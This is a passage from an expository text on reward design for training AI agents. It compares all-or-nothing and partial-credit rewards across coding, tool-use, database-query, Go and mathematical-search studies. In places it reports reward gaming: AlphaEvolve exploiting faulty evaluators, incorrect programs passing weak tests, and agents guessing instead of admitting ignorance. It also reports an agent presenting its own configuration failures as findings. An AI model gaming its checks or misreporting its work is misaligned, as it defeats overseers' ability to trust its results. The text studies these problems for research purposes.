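With one attempt, the two rewards gave nearly equal results except on Qwen3-4B, where the all-or-nothing reward was 2.2 points ahead. With 16 attempts, it was ahead by about two points every time.

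These leads are small for a test of this size. The first model could solve 15 of the 403 problems only after all-or-nothing training and 8 only after pass-rate training. If the two rewards were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that partial credit didn't help than that it did harm.

Partial credit also didn't make more problems solvable. On the training problems, both versions of the first model solved the same 2,650 and failed the same 774, and their results differed on only 97.

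The pass-rate reward had a clear lead early in training with GRPO. The lead was smaller with RLOO, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one program in a group of 16 passes a tenth of the tests and the rest pass none. GRPO gives that program an advantage of about 3.9, exactly what it would get if it had passed every test. RLOO doesn't divide, so it gives the program an advantage of 0.1, compared with 1 if it had passed every test. Small amounts of partial credit therefore affect training much more with GRPO, whether or not they reflect real progress.

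Li and colleagues tried two refinements on the first model. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. Switching from the pass-rate reward to the all-or-nothing reward after 256 updates gave 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

### Why the partial passes cancelled out

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the programs tended to pass either all the tests or none, which would have made the pass rate almost an all-or-nothing reward. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs had a score between 0 and 1.

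They then checked whether these scores pushed the model in a useful direction. They took the first model at an early point in training and picked 392 problems for which none of its 16 programs was correct. For each problem, they obtained a correct program *y* from a stronger model. They then made one tiny GRPO update using the 16 failed programs and measured how much it changed the probability of *y*:

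$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the problem, and a positive Δ means the update made the correct program more likely. Under the all-or-nothing reward, Δ is exactly zero because all 16 programs get the same reward. Under the pass-rate reward, Δ was very close to zero for most problems. When Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, Δ became clearly positive under both rewards.

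To find out why, they repeated the measurement with one failed program at a time. Within the same group, some programs raised the probability of the correct answer and others lowered it, so their effects nearly cancelled out.

One of the problems shows how partial credit can favor the wrong program. It asked for each number in a grid to be replaced with the product of all the others, given as the remainder after division by 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and then divided by each number in turn. The product of a large grid is enormous, which made the program too slow, but it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a better approach but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward encouraged the first program and discouraged the second, although the second was closer to a correct solution.

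To see how common this was, Li and colleagues used a language model to sort the failed programs for all 392 problems. A program counted as helpful if a small repair would fix it, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, was too slow, or was tailored to the tests. In 57.4% of the problems, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

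With other instructions or a different judging model, that figure ranged from 21.5% to 41.9%. A second measure varied less. Among problems with both harmful and helpful programs, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one in 36.5% of cases, with a range of 28.8% to 37.4%. So the pass rate often ranks failures wrongly, though not in most cases.

The measurement of Δ also has limits. It follows one correct program through one small update, but a real update could make a different correct program more likely, and small effects might add up over hundreds of updates. The measurement also doesn't explain why the pass-rate reward led early in training. Perhaps partial credit first taught the model simpler skills, such as writing programs that run. The experiments cover short Python problems from programming contests, and Li and colleagues leave open whether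 the results hold for agents working on large software projects.

### A customer-service agent after one update

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found a benefit from partial credit in a different setting. Their agent, the language model Qwen3-14B, handles requests from simulated shop customers, such as exchanging an item in an order. It calls tools to look up and change records, and a program checks the shop's database at the end. The agent earns the all-or-nothing reward only if the final database is correct. The graded reward depends on how many of the required changes the agent has made correctly.

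Ordinarily, copies of a model trained with different rewards soon collect different attempts, so a difference in results may come from the data as well as from the reward. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by training every copy on the same batch of attempts, collected from the untrained model. They stopped after one round because a second would have needed new attempts from each copy. They repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds.

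They also tried a reward with only three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, and two ways of concentrating credit on particular turns of the conversation. The main measure was the share of required database changes that the agent made correctly on new tasks:

| Training | Required changes made | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | 36.7% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 0.484 | about 35% |
| Graded reward, equal credit for every turn | 0.563 | 40.3% |
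| Three-level reward, equal credit for every turn | 0.560 | – |
| Graded reward, credit for turns with visible progress | 0.510 | 34.0% |
| Graded reward, credit for random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 | – |

The agent trained with the graded reward scored 0.079 higher than the one trained with the all-or-nothing reward, and the three-level reward kept 96% of that lead. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a fine scale matters little, and that graded rewards help by distinguishing between failures when every attempt in a group fails. Every attempt received the same reward in about 35% of training groups under the all-or-nothing reward, compared with 10% under the graded rewards.

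The evidence suggests that the graded reward trains the better agent, but it is not strong. The main measure itself gives partial credit, which favours an agent trained on partial credit, although the graded reward also led by 5.2 points on whole tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.079 lead runs from 0.009 to 0.149, so the true effect could be very small.

When Zhou and colleagues retested four of the trained models, the results were also quite different, with scores changing by between −0.042 and +0.159. They therefore compared models only within the same test session, which removes any variation that affects all the models alike.

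The weakest claim is that the all-or-nothing reward left the agent worse than it was without training. This happened in four of the five repetitions, but the average drop was only 0.038, or less than two points on whole tasks.

### Why it hurt to reward single turns

GRPO gives every turn the same advantage. When credit went only to the turns that made progress, the agent completed fewer tasks after training than before.

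To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, find the order, find the replacement product and then record the exchange. Successful attempts needed five to eight such calls. Only the last call changes the database, so it was the only turn with visible progress in 98% of attempts. Suppose a successful attempt has six turns and an advantage of 1.2. Ordinary GRPO gives 1.2 to all six turns, while concentrated credit gives 1.2 to the last turn and zero to the other five. Training with concentrated credit then reinforces the final command but not the lookups that supplied its order and product numbers.

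Giving the credit to a random turn did about as badly as giving it to the turn the program picked (0.513 compared with 0.510). If the harm had come from the program picking the wrong turn, a random turn should have done even worse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm came from leaving most of the chain without credit.

In the six-turn example, ordinary GRPO also gives six times as much credit in total, which might explain its lead. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a different model, ToolACE-2-8B, on a second set of tool-using tasks, and repeated the experiment 20 times. They found that both the total credit and how it is spread across turns matter. When the total was the same, giving it all to one turn lowered the task completion rate by 4.8 points compared with dividing it among all the turns. Giving it to every turn with a tool call worked about as well as dividing it among all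 of them. Giving every turn the full advantage, as ordinary GRPO does, raised the completion rate by another 3.3 points.

Each turn can be credited with all the progress that comes after it, which uses information about progress without neglecting the early turns. The lookups then share in the credit for the exchange. On the second set of tasks, this did at least as well as dividing the credit equally. Potential-based shaping needs the same precaution when a training method scores individual steps.

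### Database columns, shuffled paragraphs and software patches

In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) found that an all-or-nothing reward worked better than a graded one. They trained a model to answer questions by writing database queries. The model first selects the columns it needs and then writes a query using only those columns. Query-writing always had an all-or-nothing reward. For column selection, they tried both kinds of reward, basing each on the model's own successful queries for the same question.

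The all-or-nothing reward gave credit only when the model selected exactly the set of columns that appeared most often in those queries. The graded reward gave credit for the fraction of a successful query's columns that the model selected, minus a penalty for columns that no successful query used. The model answered 63.6% of 1,534 test questions correctly before this training, 65.3% after training with the all-or-nothing reward, and 62.1% after training with the graded one.

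A made-up example shows a likely reason. Suppose a question needs five columns, including the customer number that links a table of customers to a table of orders. Selecting only the other four earns a reward of 0.8, but the model can't write the query without the link. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model settled for reasonable-looking but incomplete selections like this one.

Column selection also had about twice as much influence on the updates as query-writing for much of training. The same model does both jobs, so frequent partial credit for selecting columns may have interfered with learning to write queries.

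The two rewards differed in more than partial credit. The graded reward accepted the columns of any successful query as a target, while the all-or-nothing reward accepted only the most common set. The training questions also favoured the all-or-nothing reward, because Chen and colleagues kept only those that the model had answered correctly in 2 to 14 of 16 attempts.

In another comparison, the result depended on the model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents, shuffled them, and trained models to put them back in order. The graded reward was the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, as long as the answer used each paragraph once. The all-or-nothing reward required the whole order to be right. Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on RULER, a set of other long-text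 tasks.

The two rewards gave similar results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the all-or-nothing reward did much worse for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. Xiao and colleagues suggest that successes were too rare for stable training. A model that guesses the order of *K* paragraphs gets the whole order right with probability 1/*K*!, which falls from 1 in 2 for two paragraphs to 1 in 40,320 for eight. Its average graded reward is 1/*K*, or 0.125 for eight paragraphs, so training can compare guesses even when none is fully correct. But rare successes don't explain why the Llama model learned about equally well from both rewards, since it trained on the same documents.

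In software repair, a model can get partial credit without tests if the training program rewards it for writing a patch similar to a human programmer's. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared two ways to measure that similarity. One follows an earlier method and compares the text of the patches, and the other uses a language model to compare their meaning. Training generally improved the model's repairs, and comparing meaning worked better than comparing text.

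The reward for textual similarity gave unreliable guidance when the similarity was below 0.5. A programmer can often fix a bug in several ways, so a correct patch may share few lines with the human one, and a patch that copies most of the human patch's lines may still leave the bug in place. The reward for similar meaning remained useful even when the code looked quite different.

### Why the results disagree

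The table lists the comparisons between the two kinds of reward.

| Study | Partial credit for | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Distance of an object from its target | 200 rounds of training (epochs) | All-or-nothing worked with relabelling, graded never did |
| Plappert and colleagues | Distance and angle from the target | 4.75 or 38 million steps | All-or-nothing better with relabelling, graded usually easier without |
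| Li and colleagues | Tests passed | 768 updates | Graded faster at first, no better at the end |
| Zhou and colleagues | Correct database changes | One round on one batch | Graded better |
| Chen and colleagues | Columns selected | Four passes over 2,913 questions | All-or-nothing better |
| Xiao and colleagues | Paragraphs in the right place | 14,000 documents | Equal on one model, graded much better on the other |

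Partial credit should help most when the agent rarely succeeds, because an all-or-nothing reward then gives it little to learn from. Plappert and colleagues' experiments test this best, since relabelling changed how many successes the agent learned from while the tasks stayed the same. The graded reward was usually better when the agent had few successes to learn from, and the all-or-nothing reward was usually better when it had many. The database result also fits, because Chen and colleagues had removed the questions that the model almost always got wrong. So does the competition problem on which Clay and colleagues' model started with a 3.9% success rate and gained far more from partial credit.

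But a low success rate isn't enough for partial credit to help. Li and colleagues found that it led to almost no progress even on problems where all 16 programs had failed. Zhou and colleagues saw no benefit with two weaker models, one of which completed only 2% of the tasks. These models so seldom got through the necessary steps that there was little partial success to reward. The agent that did benefit was already completing more than a third of its tasks.

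Whether partial credit goes to the attempts closest to success seems to matter more. Correct database changes usually mean the agent found the right customer and order, and Clay and colleagues chose their milestones from a known solution. By contrast, a slow program can pass 84% of its tests with an approach that has to be abandoned, and a selection of columns can be 80% complete but useless. When an agent is just starting to learn to control a robot arm, the distance reward is higher for doing nothing than for practising. The comparison in *Nemotron-Cascade* supports this explanation most directly, because both of its rewards gave partial credit and the one that measured closeness to success more accurately trained the better model.

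However, this explanation is easy to fit to results after the fact. Only Li and colleagues measured how well partial credit ranked the failures, and they used a language model to judge which programs were nearly right. A stronger test would be to collect failed attempts before training, give a programmer or another model a fixed amount of time to repair each one, and check whether the attempts with more partial credit were easier to repair. If the explanation is right, the result should predict which reward will train the better agent.

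The length of training could explain why the results on programming and customer service differ. Li and colleagues found that partial credit's early lead in programming later disappeared. Zhou and colleagues measured only the first update, so the customer-service agent's lead might also disappear with more training. Longer training doesn't always close the gap, though. The robot agents trained for millions of steps, and the two rewards still gave different results. The database model trained with partial credit ended up worse than it started, so it did more than lose an early lead.

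If partial credit helps mainly at the start, a designer could begin with it and switch to an all-or-nothing reward later. Li and colleagues tried this in a two-stage run, but the model ended up no better than one trained with the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The switch could still save time on a task where the first successes are much rarer, but none of these studies tested that.

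## Do real tasks succeed or fail as a whole?

Most of the experiments so far judged an agent by the share of tasks it fully completed. Some real tasks are worthless when half finished, and for those this is the right measure. For others, half the work is worth half as much, so the graded reward matches the real goal and the all-or-nothing reward is only a proxy for it.

### When one bad part ruins the rest

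When OpenAI released eight simulated robot tasks in 2018, its robotics team encouraged researchers to use all-or-nothing rewards because it believed they were "more realistic in robotics applications". The team gave no argument for this claim, which could mean that people have no use for a puck that stops near its target, or that a real robot can detect success more easily than it can measure progress.

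The tasks only partly support the first reading, because success depends on an arbitrary tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 cm, a puck that stops 4.9 cm away succeeds and one that stops 5.1 cm away fails, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. Inserting a plug is a better example of a task that succeeds or fails as a whole, because a plug that stops just short of the socket supplies no power.

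Tasks with many necessary parts are also close to all or nothing. They are *conjunctive*, which means that the whole works only if the first part works, and the second, and so on. If ten parts each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, the whole works

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

of the time, while the average score for the parts stays at 95%. If the parts always fail together, the whole works 95% of the time, and if no two ever fail together, it works 50% of the time. The average score alone can't tell a designer which of these is true.

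The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993. He named it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, making a product takes *n* tasks, and the worker on task *i* preserves a fraction *q*_i of the product's value on average. The value of the product is then proportional to

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

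Suppose a perfect product is worth $100 and takes ten tasks. Replacing a worker whose *q* is 0.90 with one whose *q* is 0.99 adds $8.20 if the other nine workers are also at 0.99, but only $3.50 if they are at 0.90. Kremer used this difference to explain why highly skilled workers tend to work together. Under a reward that averaged the scores for the ten tasks, the improvement would be worth 90 cents in both cases.

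Kremer's model also allows graded outcomes. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw that always takes 5% off its price. Ten such flaws leave a product that sells for 60% of the full price. The parts multiply in both cases, so a simple average is misleading even when the product can't fail outright.

### How evaluators count unfinished work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects and gives no partial credit. The projects come from fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

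Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving each project a detailed list of criteria, but the lists often failed to capture whether the project was complete. Work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

When success is rare, their measure has the same weakness as an all-or-nothing reward, because it can't show progress among the failures. In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.8%, or about six projects and two. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked evaluators which of two agents' work was closer to acceptable, and converted the answers into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 411, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The 98-point gap means Manus would win about 64% of comparisons with Gemini.

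Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time about whether work was acceptable, but only 56.9% of the time in the three-way comparisons, where chance alone would give 33%. Nearly all the work was unacceptable, so even careless evaluators would usually have agreed on whether it was acceptable. The difference in agreement therefore doesn't prove that completion is much easier to judge than partial progress.

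The share of completed projects has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November.

Each project is scored all-or-nothing, but the overall score is graded, and every project counts equally toward it. The projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%. This is lower than its share of projects by number, because the ones it completed were cheaper than average. A designer who counts only whole tasks still has to decide what counts as one task and how much each is worth.

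The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles. It gave partial credit by scoring the results against a *rubric*, a list of criteria (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that if an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

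One of the mistakes shows how a single bad part can spoil the rest of the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues note that it may have met the easier criteria. Even if all the criteria were equally hard, the chance of meeting all of them would rise late and steeply. For a task with 20 independent criteria, it changes as follows:

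| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any of the other tasks.

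### What a failed attempt is worth

Rejected work can still save time, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write. If an agent's draft takes two hours to check and three to repair, it saves five hours. If the mistakes are hard to find and checking takes eight hours, using the draft takes an hour longer than writing the report from scratch.

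The same piece of work can be a total failure for one user and half a success for another. An all-or-nothing measure suits an agent that sends its work straight to the customer. For an assistant whose work an expert will finish, a graded measure is more accurate, but it should reflect how much of the expert's time the work saves. The share of criteria met is a poor measure of time saved, because one hidden error can take longer to find than ten obvious errors take to fix.

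### Goals that are amounts

Some goals have no natural threshold for success. A rescue service, for example, aims to save as many people as possible. If someone sets it a target of 100, that target is a proxy for the goal, so the service has not failed if it saves 99 people, and it should not stop once it has saved 100.

A pass mark of this kind can do harm. Suppose one plan is certain to save 90 people, while another has a 10% chance of saving 100 and otherwise saves nobody. With a reward of 1 for saving at least 100, the first plan earns 0 and the second earns 0.1 on average, so the agent learns to choose the second, which saves an average of ten people. The reward also gives the agent no reason to prefer saving 500 people to saving 100.

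It helps to sort goals by what the designer wants:

| Kind of goal | Example | Reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a state | Plug in a charger | 1 on success, with discounting or a step penalty if speed matters |
| Maintain a state or avoid a harm | Keep a greenhouse warm | A reward for each step without a lapse, or a single reward for no lapses at all |
| Accumulate an amount | Save energy | The amount gained at each step |
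| Optimise a design | Find the lightest bridge that holds a given load | The quality of the final design, with no credit if it can't hold the load |
| Satisfy a judge | Draw a logo for a client | The judge's verdict, or a ranking if several designs compete |

For the second kind, the right reward depends on whether a lapse is recoverable. A controller that keeps the temperature in range 99.9% of the time, with each hour independent of the others, will average one bad hour in 1,000. If it heats a greenhouse whose plants recover from an hour of cold, 99.9% describes its performance well. If it runs a refrigerator full of vaccines and one warm hour spoils them all, the relevant measure is the chance that the vaccines survive all 1,000 hours, which is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

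Most jobs combine several kinds of goal. The cup-carrying robot has to reach the table, keep the coffee in the cup throughout and avoid hitting anyone. To combine all three into a single reward, the designer has to decide how much spilled coffee is as bad as a bruise. Any such reward implies an answer, even if the designer never considered the question.

### Winning by a little or by a lot

The choice of reward also changes how much risk an agent takes. Suppose one policy for playing a game, A, always wins by 1 point. Another, B, wins by 30 points with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses by 10. Its average margin is

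$$0.7 \times 30 - 0.3 \times 10 = 18$$

Agent A wins every game and agent B wins 70% of them. A reward for winning therefore favours A, but a reward equal to the score margin favours B by 18 to 1.

An agent rewarded for winning isn't always cautious, though. Suppose it is behind and can either lose by 1 for certain or try a wild attack that wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 50. It will choose the attack, for the same reason the rescue service with a pass mark chose the worse plan. In a tournament where only wins count, the attack is the right choice.

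Each game of Go has both a winner and a margin of victory, so a program can be rewarded for either. DeepMind rewarded its program AlphaGo only for winning, and it became known for giving up points late in games it was already winning. In 2017 it won its first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point.

KataGo, a later program, also values the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, had it choose moves to maximise

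$$u(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here *x* is the final margin, sign(*x*) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *b* is the width of the board, and *x*₀ is the margin the program expects when it starts searching for a move. The weight *c* was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens at both ends, so the second term stays between −*c* and *c*.

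With *c* = 0.5, *b* = 19 and *x*₀ = 0, the two policies from the example score as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 100% | 70% |
| Average margin | 1 | 18 |
| KataGo's measure | 1.02 | 0.58 |

KataGo would choose A, as AlphaGo would, but it would accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for more points. With *c* = 0.4, finishing ten points above the expected margin is worth about as much as raising the chance of winning by six percentage points. The next ten points are worth only about four percentage points. Wu made additional points count for less so that the program would gain points in simple and likely ways without taking risks for huge gains.

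Wu added the margin to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with an advantage. When one side is far ahead, almost every move leaves the chance of winning unchanged, so a reward for winning alone barely distinguishes a good move from a careless one. Wu also points out that the program can learn from the margin even in positions that are already won or lost.

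A program can learn from the details of a game without being rewarded for them. Wu writes that training on wins alone provides "only one noisy binary result per entire game", and the neural network has to infer from that result where it went wrong. KataGo's network therefore also learned to predict the final margin and which player would own each point on the board. If it lost because it had misjudged one corner, its largest prediction errors were in that corner. In comparison runs, these extra predictions made learning more efficient. They do not change which moves the program counts as good, so they are less risky than rewarding it for territory.

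### When the goal really is a score

Some mathematical problems ask for the best possible object of a certain kind, and any improvement on the record is a new result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for such objects. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator program runs and scores them, and the next round starts from the best ones. This is evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, but the score serves the same purpose as a reward.

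*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 67 problems. The system rediscovered the best known solution in most of them and found a better one in several. One problem is to find a constant that mathematicians had placed between 1.28 and 1.50992. Every suitable function gives an upper bound on the constant, so the evaluator could score each function by its bound, and even a small reduction was real progress.

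In search like this, only the best result matters. The system usually evolved programs that search for an object, ran each one for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best object it found. This leads to a third attitude to risk, in which a method with a worse average can be the better choice. Suppose one method always finds an object that scores 90, while another finds one that scores 60 in 99% of tries and 95 in the other 1%. After 1,000 tries, the second method will almost certainly have found a 95, even though its average is much lower.

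Partial credit can help even with a problem that is partly all or nothing. In one such problem, AlphaEvolve had to arrange cylinders so that each touched all the others. Georgiev and colleagues had more success, and sooner, when they scored arrangements by the distances between cylinders rather than by the number that touched. The distance-based score could improve as two cylinders got closer, even before they touched. Distance was a safe proxy in this case because a mathematician can check the final arrangement exactly.

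AlphaEvolve also exploited faults in its evaluators. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator may check it at only a finite number of points, so a function can pass and still be negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues call this kind of exploitation the "cheating phenomenon", and the loopholes they list include such approximations and unreliable answers from cheap language models. So even when the real goal is a score, the program that computes it still has to measure it correctly.

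They found that the system worked best when its score rose smoothly as solutions improved, and that it sometimes struggled otherwise. For yes-or-no problems, such as whether a statement has a proof, a checker can confirm a finished proof, but there may be no obvious way to score a partial one.

### Goals that no reward for single steps can express

Sorting goals by kind assumes that some reward fits each of them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no *Markov* reward fits some goals. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, so it can't depend on what happened earlier.

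Suppose a robot passes two plants in turn and must water exactly one of them, and all it can observe is which plant is in front of it. Let *a* be the extra return it gets from watering the first plant, and *b* the extra return from watering the second:

| Policy | Extra return |
|---|---|
| Water neither | 0 |
| Water only the first | *a* |
| Water only the second | *b* |
| Water both | *a* + *b* |

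*b* has to be positive for watering only the second plant to get more reward than watering neither, but negative for watering only the first to get more than watering both. No reward can meet both conditions, however many values it can take.

Abel and colleagues give a similar example with two states, and another in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and that share grew as the policies in a set became less alike.

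Other examples are less troubling. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also describes two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, but nobody would notice the difference.

When a suitable reward exists, an algorithm by Abel and colleagues can find it efficiently, as long as rewards can be any number. If the designer allows only a fixed list of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Graded rewards are easier to design in this sense, but the result concerns which policies are best, not how fast an agent learns them.

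The simplest remedy is to give the robot a memory. If the state records whether it watered the first plant, the designer can make the reward for the second decision depend on the first. A designer can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can pick it out. For the plants, one reward could count those watered and another those left dry, and a policy would be acceptable only if both counts were at least one.

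A language model already has the memory, because its state includes everything it has written. A verifier that reads the whole answer can easily check for exactly one of two things. But even that kind of reward can't express a goal about many answers taken together. Suppose a designer wants a model that answers "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half. If heads earns *h* and tails earns *t*, a model that says heads with probability *p* earns on average

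$$p\,h + (1-p)\,t$$

This is a straight line in *p*, so it is highest at one end unless *h* and *t* are equal, in which case every *p* gives the same value. So a reward that scores each answer separately can't make an even split the unique best policy.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sutton and Barto noted that even a designer who can write the task metric as a reward may get better results with a different reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) compares the designer with evolution, which selects for reproductive success but produced animals that find more immediate things rewarding, such as the taste of food.

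Singh and colleagues define the best reward as the one that leads a particular agent to the highest average fitness over its lifetime, across the environments it might face. Fitness here plays the part of the task metric. They tested the idea in an earlier version of Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty grid, where the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each over simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and found that this one worked best:

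| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best reward found | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |

Thirst has no direct effect on fitness, but the first two columns show that the best reward function gives a hungry agent slightly less reward when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one had a penalty like this. The penalty lets the agent learn immediately that drinking is useful, which it would otherwise have to work out from meals many steps later.

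The thirst penalty here is 0.04, and performance was worse when it was larger or smaller. Participant P25 was right to penalize thirst but set the penalty at 1.3, more than 30 times too large, in a reward that kept the agent at the water.

Part of the advantage comes from how the agent explores. Agents did very badly when they received a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues suspect that this reward led to poor exploration, a problem Koenig and Simmons had already traced to rewards of this kind. But rewards that could be negative whenever the agent was hungry also did worse than the best reward, so exploration isn't the whole explanation.

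In a second experiment, the best reward was even less directly tied to fitness. The agent could get food only by opening a box and eating at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 rewards still gave a hungry agent a slightly better score for having a box half-open. The agent spent that time learning to open boxes, so it could start eating almost immediately once there was food. An agent rewarded only for eating had to learn about boxes from the beginning when food appeared.

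Singh and colleagues compare the extra rewards to play and curiosity in animals, which probably became enjoyable because they helped earlier generations survive and reproduce. In the experiments, the extra rewards help because the agent has a short life and a simple way of learning. Its learning method would eventually find the best policy for whatever reward it received, so with unlimited time there would be much less reason to reward anything except eating.

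A task can therefore succeed or fail as a whole and still call for a graded reward in training. But finding a good one takes a lot of work. Singh and colleagues could test thousands of rewards because simulating a small grid takes little computation and a program can count meals without error.

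## Can an all-or-nothing reward be gamed too?

An all-or-nothing reward can be gamed, even though it gives a robot arm nothing for picking up a brick and never stacking it. A program still has to check whether the agent succeeded, and that check is only a proxy for the goal. A coding agent, for example, gets the full reward when its code passes the tests, even if the code doesn't work for the customer. An agent can also guess whenever it doesn't know an answer, because a wrong guess scores no worse than an honest "I don't know".

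### Wrong programs that pass

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a bad solution can pass the tests, using a contest problem that asks for the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program walks up from each node to the root, which takes roughly *n* × *d* steps for a tree with *n* nodes and *d* levels. With 100,000 nodes, a random tree is only a few dozen levels deep, so the program needs a few million steps at most. If the tree is one long chain, it needs about five billion steps and runs out of time. The program would pass a test suite made of random trees, because a random tree is almost never a chain.

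To see how common such false passes are, the researchers measured the *precision* of test suites, which is the share of passing programs that are really correct. They got the true verdicts from the contest sites' own judges and official tests. The table compares TACO, an existing collection of problems and tests, with their own collection, HardTests, on programs by a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Difficulty of problem | Precision, TACO | Precision, HardTests |
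|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 70.8% |
| 4 and above | 17.8% | 55.9% |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. HardTests did much better, but 44% of the programs that passed its tests were still wrong.

Even a fairly accurate test suite can reward mostly wrong programs when correct ones are rare. Suppose it passes 90% of correct programs and only 4% of wrong ones. If half of a model's 1,000 programs are correct, 450 correct programs and 20 wrong ones pass, so 96% of the passing programs are correct. If only ten of the 1,000 are correct, nine correct programs and about 40 wrong ones pass, so only 18% of the passing programs are correct. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a very large weight to a lone success in a group, and on problems the model rarely solves, the lone program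 that passes is usually wrong.

The measurements fit this arithmetic. On the same hard problems, TACO's precision was 63.3% for programs by GPT-4o, a stronger model that presumably solved more of them. He and colleagues also attribute the difference partly to weaker programmers writing more programs that are correct but too slow, which small tests can't expose. Running out of time accounted for 30% of the wrong programs by language models, but only 15% of those by people.

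To address this, they aimed tests at likely mistakes. Small inputs that a language model wrote directly had a precision of only 8% on the hardest problems. Adding larger random inputs, generated by programs the model wrote, raised the precision to 48%. The model then described several flawed solutions to each problem and wrote generators for inputs that would make those solutions fail, which raised the precision to 56%. The expected outputs came from programs written by human contestants.

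The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with the same all-or-nothing reward, changing only the tests. Before training, the model solved 38.5% of 105 new problems in one attempt. The copy trained on HardTests solved 39.4%, and the copy trained on TACO's tests solved 37.0%. Within ten attempts, the original model solved 59 of the problems, the TACO copy 60 and the HardTests copy 68. A lead of eight problems after one training run each is weak evidence, though it is in the expected direction.

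### Copying the answers from the tests

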